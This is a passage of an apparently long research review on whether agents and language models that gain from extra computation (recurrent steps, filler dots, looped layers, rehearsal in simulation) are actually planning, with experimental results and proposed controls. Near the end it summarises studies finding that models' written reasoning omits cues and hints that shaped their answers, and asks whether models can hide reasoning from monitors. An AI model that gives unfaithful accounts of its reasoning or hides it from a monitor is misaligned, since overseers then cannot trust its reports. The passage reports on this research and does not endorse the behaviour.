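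f = σ( FORGET[ x, tanh(c) ] )

I = tanh( INPUT[ x, tanh(c) ] )

new c = f × c + (1 − f) × I

Here x is the encoded observation, FORGET and INPUT are layers of trained weights, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The cell is much like a ConvLSTM cell, except that a single gate, f, sets both how much old content it keeps and how much new content it writes. IRU-5 makes five such updates and IRU-10 makes ten, with the same number of parameters.

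The researchers trained these networks on 31 tasks. Twenty-five come from OGBench, a collection of simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks that agents learn from recorded data. Four are Boxpick tasks, in which the agent carries boxes to targets on a 6×6 grid. The other two are versions of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbors.

Networks with more recurrent steps usually did better, though performance often peaked at five steps. Going from one step to ten raised the success rate by up to ten times on the hardest Boxpick and robot-arm tasks, but made little difference in navigation.

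Ghugare and colleagues also compared IRU-10 with a ResNet, which used about twice the computation and up to five times the parameters, and with a plain feedforward network about the size of the IRU. These are the success rates on training tasks at the end of training:

| Task | IRU-10 | ResNet | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick, four boxes between neighboring quarters | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
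| Boxpick, three boxes between neighboring quarters | 99.7% | 99.7% | 60.5% |
| Boxpick, one of four boxes out of place | 95.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% |
| Boxpick, two of four boxes out of place | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Lights Out, 3×3 | 100% | 84.2% | 0.5% |

On the six unseen tasks that took longer to solve, the IRU beat the plain network in every case and the ResNet in four.

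The amount of computation can't explain the IRU's lead over the ResNet, because the ResNet used more. Repetition isn't enough either, since a ResNet block applied repeatedly did not benefit in the same way. An LSTM block did slightly better than the IRU. The gates that control what the network keeps and overwrites seem to matter, perhaps because they let it preserve a partial result while working on the rest.

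Lights Out, where the IRU had its largest lead, is an odd test of planning. The order of the presses doesn't affect the final pattern, and pressing a switch twice has no net effect, so finding a solution means solving a set of equations for which switches to press. A network that solved them step by step would need to represent which lights each switch flips, which is a kind of model, but it would not have to simulate a sequence of future boards.

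### The value of compute

Ghugare and colleagues proposed a way to measure where in an episode computation matters most. They let the agent use a network with fewer recurrent steps for n moves and then return to the larger number. The value of compute is what this loses:

VoC_n = v(s_0) − [ rewards during the n moves + γ^n · v(s_n) ]

In this formula, v is the value under the policy with more steps, and the rewards are discounted. Suppose a state has a value of 0.9 under IRU-5. The agent uses IRU-1 for three moves, receives no reward, and arrives in a state with a value of 0.8 under IRU-5. With γ = 0.99, the value of compute is 0.9 − 0.99³ × 0.8, or about 0.12.

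On the Boxpick task with four boxes, the value of compute rose with the number of moves the agent made using IRU-1. This value was highest in the first half of the episode and fell toward zero near the end, when most boxes were in place. DRC networks show a similar pattern in Sokoban, where they pace mostly at the start of a level.

However, IRU-1 and IRU-5 are separately trained networks, so the measure compares a weak policy with a strong one. Any weak policy might do the most harm early, when the most can still go wrong. Replacing IRU-1 with a partly trained IRU-5 of similar skill would test whether the pattern depends on computing time.

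### Better data or a better policy

More recurrent steps could help during training because the agent explores better and so learns from better experience, or because the network can represent a better policy. Ghugare and colleagues separated these explanations by training two agents side by side. An active agent collected experience as usual, and a passive agent learned only from that data.

Giving the passive agent five recurrent steps produced the largest improvement, even when the active agent used only one and played badly. So the active agent's experience already contained nearly everything needed to learn a strong policy. Giving the active agent more steps helped the passive agent only slightly on training tasks and made it slightly worse on new ones.

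In the reverse experiment, a one-step agent learned from a five-step agent's data and did worse than a one-step agent that collected its own data. Learning from another agent's data is generally harder, so the result may not reflect a limit on what one step can compute.

Exploration seems to matter more in Hanna and Corrado's setting. They prove that a thought can make rewards easier to find if it leads to a policy that reaches the goal more often. If the agent starts with a 1% chance of reaching the goal, and thinking gives it a 30% chance of switching to a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, its chance of reaching the goal rises to at least 6%. In the grid, the letters probably helped this way, because random wandering almost never earned the reward.

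The results from the passive agents suggest that better exploration is unlikely to explain why recurrent steps help in Boxpick. They don't show whether the better policy comes from planning or from some other long computation.

### Steps in training and steps afterward

Ghugare and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of steps, so their results don't measure the gain from extra time. Forced no-ops can't help an IRU, because it starts from a blank cell at every move. The closest equivalent would be to train an IRU with five steps and run it for ten.

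Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexLoop*, made trained IRU-5 policies act after fewer steps than in training. The policies did very badly until close to the fifth step. LSTM policies showed the same pattern.

Training rewarded only the output after the fifth step, so it did not push the network to produce a usable answer earlier. This result therefore doesn't show that the network needs five steps to plan. Wang and colleagues prove that the extreme case is possible in any task with bounded returns. Their construction gives the network a very good policy, a very bad one, and a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step. The network follows the bad policy while the counter is below 5 and the good one from then on.

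This network's performance goes from close to the worst possible at four steps to close to the best at five, although it uses the steps only to count. It is even simpler than the corridor, since the repeated step does not depend on the state of the environment or the goal.

Wang and colleagues then trained the policies further so that each step's output resembled the next one's, and let them stop once their choice of action had settled. On the 4×5 version of Lights Out, the policies averaged only 2.84 steps and solved 74.7% of training puzzles, compared with 73.2% for the original five-step policies. Much of the apparent need for five steps had come from how the networks were trained. In Boxpick the policies still used about 4.5 steps, so the extra computation may be more necessary there.

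A DRC network is less likely to depend on a simple counter, because it keeps its memory between moves and has to act after every environment step. DRC(3,3), for example, needs usable outputs after three, six, nine ticks and so on. That may also be why it copes well with a pause. Wang and colleagues leave it to future work to run their policies for longer than in training, so their experiments don't show whether an IRU would also gain from extra time.

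### Does thinking need earlier training?

Ghugare and colleagues present their theorem as a reply to Hanna and Corrado, whom they describe as arguing that extra computation is useful mainly because it lets an agent draw on training in many tasks. They object that extra computation can be valuable without such training, and their own networks learned from scratch.

Hanna and Corrado's Theorem 5 requires only that the current policy behave better in one thought state than in another, regardless of where the difference came from. They suggested that agents might acquire such differences by training on many tasks, which they wrote "could be a key ingredient", and they called their grid experiment a proof of concept.

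The two papers also differ in what counts as extra computation. Hanna and Corrado's agent chooses whether to think, and it loses time when it does. Ghugare and colleagues fixed the number of recurrent steps in advance, and those steps took no time in the environment. Both papers' conclusions can be right, because Hanna and Corrado studied when training leads an agent to choose to think, while Ghugare and colleagues studied whether more computation can improve a policy.

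They do conflict over what the best policy looks like. In Hanna and Corrado's theory, a fully trained agent gains nothing from thinking. That doesn't follow if computation is limited, because the best action may take longer to compute than one step allows. A network might then keep using extra steps no matter how long it trains. Limited computation seems the more realistic assumption for real networks.

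The experiments with recurrent steps don't fully rule out that varied training plays a role, either. The networks had no earlier training, but they learned to reach many goals from many starting positions, which is training on many tasks in a looser sense. DRC networks also learned from scratch, but on hundreds of thousands of Sokoban levels. A stricter test would be to train a recurrent policy from scratch on a single goal and check whether more steps still helped.

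### From a gain to a model

Hanna and Corrado's theory describes a specific way for an agent without a model to gain from extra time, which weakens the inference from a gain to a model. It doesn't show how often this happens. Someone who thought it nearly impossible should now take it seriously, but the theory gives no particular reason to raise the chance of a gain without planning if it was already set at 0.4, as in the Bayes example.

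The theory also allows planning, because it places almost no limits on what a thought does. A thought state could contain a search tree, and each thought action could extend the tree by one move. As in the corridor, policy iteration would select those thoughts because they lead to better behavior.

To distinguish a plan from a switch to a better general policy, an experimenter could let a DRC network pause on one Sokoban level, copy its memory into the network at the start of a different level, and see how well it plays. If the pause had switched the network to a better general policy, some of the benefit should carry over, whereas a plan for the first level would be useless on the second and might even make its play worse. The planned paths that researchers have found in DRC networks are specific to each level, so a general switch is unlikely to be the whole explanation for these networks.

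The Policy Hierarchy Theorem weakens the inference from gains to planning more broadly, because extra time can be valuable even when there is no future to plan for. A gain shows only that the agent had not finished some useful computation, which may not have involved predicting the effects of actions.

Rusch and colleagues trained probes on the activations of their Looped Actor to study what its loops compute in Sokoban. The probes predicted the pushes of an optimal solution, choosing among 16 combinations of box and direction. From the first loop to the sixteenth, their accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push, from 30% to 45% for the fourth push, and from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth push.

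The result for the next push is weak evidence of planning, because any network that gradually settles on a good move would show it. The rise for the fourth push is more informative, since the agent doesn't yet need information about that push to act. But Rusch and colleagues did not edit the activations, so it is unclear whether the network uses this information.

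## Language-model agents given more inference compute

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software tools or a robot, so that some of its text becomes actions. A DRC network does a fixed amount of computation per step, but there are at least four ways a language-model agent can do more computation before it acts, and each can raise its success rate without any planning.

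| Extra computation | How it could help without planning | What would point to planning |
|---|---|---|
| A longer written chain of reasoning | The model writes down intermediate results and reads them back | The text predicts what actions would lead to, and changing a prediction changes the action |
| Repeated passes through the same layers | The model refines its answer, or finishes a computation that training spread over many passes | The activations contain predicted outcomes that affect the choice |
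| Several sampled answers, then a selection | One of the attempts happens to succeed | The selection depends on predicted outcomes, before the agent has tried anything |
| Simulating an action before taking it | The simulation turns up facts about the present situation | The gain disappears when the simulator stops predicting the effects of actions |

The first two rows overlap, since *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes written reasoning as itself a form of iterative refinement.

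### Several attempts and a checker

Suppose an agent's attempts at a task are independent, each succeeds with probability 0.2, and a checker always recognizes a success. If the agent makes eight attempts, they all fail with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.83. The success rate rises by about 63 percentage points, although no attempt involves more foresight than the first. Without the checker, the agent would have to pick an attempt at random and would still succeed only 20% of the time.

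Real gains are usually smaller because tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent succeeds with probability 0.4 on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average success rate for one attempt is still 0.2, but eight attempts raise it only to 0.49. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4's success rate on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, rose from 64% with one real attempt to 79% with two, 90% with four and 95% with 16. If the tasks had been equally hard and the checker perfect, success would have reached 87% with two attempts and 98% with four.

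An agent that uses sampling meets the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning if its checker compares predicted results before the agent acts. If the checker instead evaluates the results of real attempts, the agent is using trial and error.

### Dots in place of reasoning

A written chain of reasoning gives a model both content to use and more computation. Researchers can separate the two by replacing the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots, which adds positions for the model to compute at but no reasoning content.

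In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carried tens. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both columns, which counts as zero. On lists of 12 items, networks that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, which was close to guessing, while networks that had dots before the answer were right 100% of the time. On a related task with pairs, accuracy was 78.7% without dots, 93.6% with them and 95.1% with written steps.

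The networks learned to use the dots only if they also trained on written solutions that split the problem into independent sums. Training on dots alone didn't work, and neither did training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Dots let the networks do more calculations in parallel, but not write down a result and continue from it. Filler is therefore probably not much help in working out the effects of a long series of moves.

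Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, added a pause token to a model with a billion parameters. When they used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the model improved on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain, 18 points, was on SQuAD, a task that requires no planning, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage of text. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the score rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave fewer and smaller gains, and lowered the GSM8K score.

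Commercial models from 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler, but some larger models now benefit from it without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put filler between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help, which counts against the idea that filler only makes the model answer better in general.

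Brauer and colleagues also read the model's activations at the dots. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. When the researchers copied the activations at the dots from one question to another, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

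The same kind of evidence supports planning in DRC networks, where researchers decoded a plan and then changed it. Here, though, the dots hold the intermediate results of a calculation. A model can therefore gain 30 points from the dots on a task with no actions to plan, through a process that researchers have partly traced.

### More passes through the same layers

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a language model that can run the same four layers any number of times before it writes each token. Using the same weights, Huginn solved none of the GSM8K problems with one pass through those layers and 34.8% with 32 passes.

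The model was trained with a random number of passes that averaged 32, so stopping after one pass interrupts its computation early, as when Wang and colleagues stopped recurrent policies before their fifth step. Most of the large gain up to 32 passes therefore comes from restoring the amount of computation the model was trained to use, rather than from extra time.

Huginn needed fewer passes on easier tasks. About eight were enough on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a text. On a set of science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained no worked examples, but after about 32 when it contained 25 to 50. More passes helped when the model had more to read, so a benefit from longer computation need not come from planning.

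Huginn also wrote out its reasoning in that GSM8K test. When Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made it answer directly in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, it solved 3.1% of problems with four passes and 4.9% with 32, and did no better with up to 256. With written reasoning, it solved 24.9% under the same strict scoring. The extra passes seem to have helped mainly by improving the written steps, and could not replace those steps.

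If Huginn reasoned step by step inside its loop, intermediate results should appear before final ones. In calculating 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the 6 should become likely before the 7. Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 67 problems that Huginn had solved, but the final answer ranked above the intermediate result from the early passes. They note that their methods could have missed a subtler form of reasoning.

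Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied Huginn and three other looped models. In three of the four, the activations soon settled into a cycle, with each layer doing nearly the same thing on every pass. We'd expect this from iterative refinement, but a planner's activations could also settle once it had finished its plan.

### Judging actions before taking them

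*Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that judges possible actions before taking one. The agent either controls a simulated robot that does household tasks, such as packing objects into containers, or puts objects into a cupboard with several compartments. At each step, one copy of a language model samples several candidate actions. A second copy writes a short assessment of each one and scores it from 0 to 100, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action. A third copy then assesses what happened, and later reassesses the action with hindsight. The first two copies are trained on the third copy's assessments during the task.

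| Version of the agent | Household tasks completed | Objects that fit in the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring, no learning from outcomes | 10.4% | 44.5% |
| Scoring only | 12.5% | 45.2% |
| Learning from outcomes only | 11.5% | 53.5% |
| Both | 33.7% | 60.2% |

Scoring actions in advance added 22.2 points on household tasks and 6.7 on the cupboard task when the agent learned from outcomes, but only 2.1 and 0.7 points when it did not. An agent can therefore evaluate every action beforehand and gain little, probably because its evaluations are poor. A tree search that looked up to three moves ahead completed 15.4% of household tasks and used five to eight times as much compute as the full method.

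Hong and colleagues tested whether the gain came just from running for longer by giving three times as many steps to the agent without scoring or learning. It completed 8.5% of tasks, compared with 8.8% with the original number of steps. This rules out extra steps as the explanation for the gain, but not extra computation before each action. A closer control would sample the same candidates and write assessments of the same length, but choose among the candidates at random.

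Hong and colleagues also compared choosing one action at a time with writing out a sequence of 5 to 10 actions, taking the first and then planning again. Writing sequences fitted 57.8% of objects into the cupboard, compared with 60.2% for single actions, but put slightly more in the correct compartment (25.8% against 25.3%). They conclude that planning whole sequences harms performance, but the results look more like a tie. A tie would still favor single actions, which used a fifth of the computation.

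They argue that long sequences waste computation because the agent can't tell in advance whether an object will fit. Choosing one action at a time can still involve foresight. Training with hindsight teaches the scoring model to give a low score to placing a small object in a large compartment if it would later block a bigger one. The model may compute this consequence when it scores the action, or the score may only reflect similar placements that went badly before. In the second case, the agent acts on a stored value, as a background planner does. The experiments don't distinguish between the two cases.

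### Rehearsing a task in simulation

Li and colleagues studied office and customer-service agents, for which trial and error can be risky because some actions, such as deleting a record, are hard to undo. Their agent first rehearses the whole task. Whenever it picks an action during a rehearsal, a simulator (the same language model in another role) makes up to six read-only queries to the real system and predicts how the system would respond. After several rehearsals, the model scores them, and the agent carries out the best one in the real system.

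The average success rate across three models and all the tasks rose from 48.2% with one rehearsal to 67.0% with 16. With a simpler simulator, which predicts each response in one go from a fixed summary of the system, the rate rose from 13.2% to 22.8%.

The better simulator led by 35 points with one rehearsal and by 44 points with 16. Since a single rehearsal leaves nothing to select from, most of the 44-point lead came from better rehearsals rather than from choosing among them. The simulated responses clearly influence this agent's actions, because it reads them before choosing each later action.

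It is less clear that the simulator's advantage comes from predicting the effects of actions. In OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, it predicted the next response correctly 82% of the time, compared with 6% for the simpler simulator. But many of an agent's actions only look something up, so the correct response is whatever the record already contains. The simpler simulator wrongly predicted that some folders were empty, a mistake that a simulator with access to the real folders avoids without predicting any change. Measuring accuracy separately for actions that change something would show how much of the gain comes from predicting consequences.

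Li and colleagues also made the simulator choose all its queries in advance, which lowered success in every group of tasks. However, in seven of the eight groups, the drops for GPT-5.4 and a much smaller Qwen model matched to within 0.01 points, although their success rates were quite different. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so this comparison deserves little weight until someone explains the match.

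Rehearsal can also do worse than acting directly. In AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve everyday apps, GPT-5.4 succeeded 72.0% of the time with one real attempt and 65.3% of the time with the best of 16 rehearsals. An agent that acts directly gets real responses as it goes, which can help more than a lot of simulation.

### Whether written predictions drive the action

Hong and colleagues' agent is designed so that the score determines the action. But the written assessment that comes with the score may have little influence on the score. For example, the model could write that an object will block the compartment but give a low score for some other reason.

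Brauer and colleagues summarize several studies of whether written reasoning reflects what drives a model's answers. Turpin and colleagues found that models' explanations were plausible but left out a misleading cue in the prompt that had affected their answers. Chen and colleagues found that the rate at which reasoning models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings. Emmons and colleagues argue that when a model can't do a task without writing its reasoning down, it has difficulty hiding that reasoning from a monitor. So the written reasoning is more likely to affect the answer when the task is hard for the model.

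These results mostly concern answers to questions, so an agent's predictions need a more specific test. An experimenter could stop the agent after it has written "the large box will no longer fit," change this to "the large box will still fit," and let it continue. If the agent's action depends on the prediction, this edit should change the action more often than a rewording that keeps the meaning. This would be equivalent to editing the planned box pushes in a DRC network.

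### When more thinking does not help

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. Some are simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, and longer reasoning gave some models more opportunity to be distracted by those details. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li et al., 2025) found that software agents that tended to reason at length instead of checking their environment solved fewer problems. This is a correlation, and harder problems could cause both the long reasoning and the failures.

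More thinking also can't supply information that the model failed to take in. An agent that misreads a picture of a Sokoban board may plan at length and still fail, so the lack of a gain could be due to misreading the board rather than an absence of planning.

### Tasks that need no planning

Language models gain from extra computation on arithmetic, reading and recall, so a gain on a planning task is by itself weak evidence of planning. As a control, the test must also measure the same model's gain on comparable tasks that require no planning. If an agent gains 12 points on planning tasks and 10 on the control tasks, only about 2 points can be attributed to planning.

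The two kinds of task have to be equally hard without extra computation, since a model that already solves 95% of the control tasks has little room to improve. They should also involve similar amounts of text and similar numbers of actions. In the cupboard task, for example, one version could have compartments in which a badly placed object blocks a later one, so the agent would have to consider what each placement leads to. In the other, every object would fit anywhere, but the agent would have to solve an arithmetic problem to find out where each one belongs, which requires thought but not about the consequences of a placement.

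One control task is not enough, because gains vary widely even on tasks that require no planning. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy by 30 points on systems of equations but by only 3 on sums of two facts. An agent's 15-point gain on a planning task would look like strong evidence of planning if the sums were the only control, but like no evidence if the equations were.
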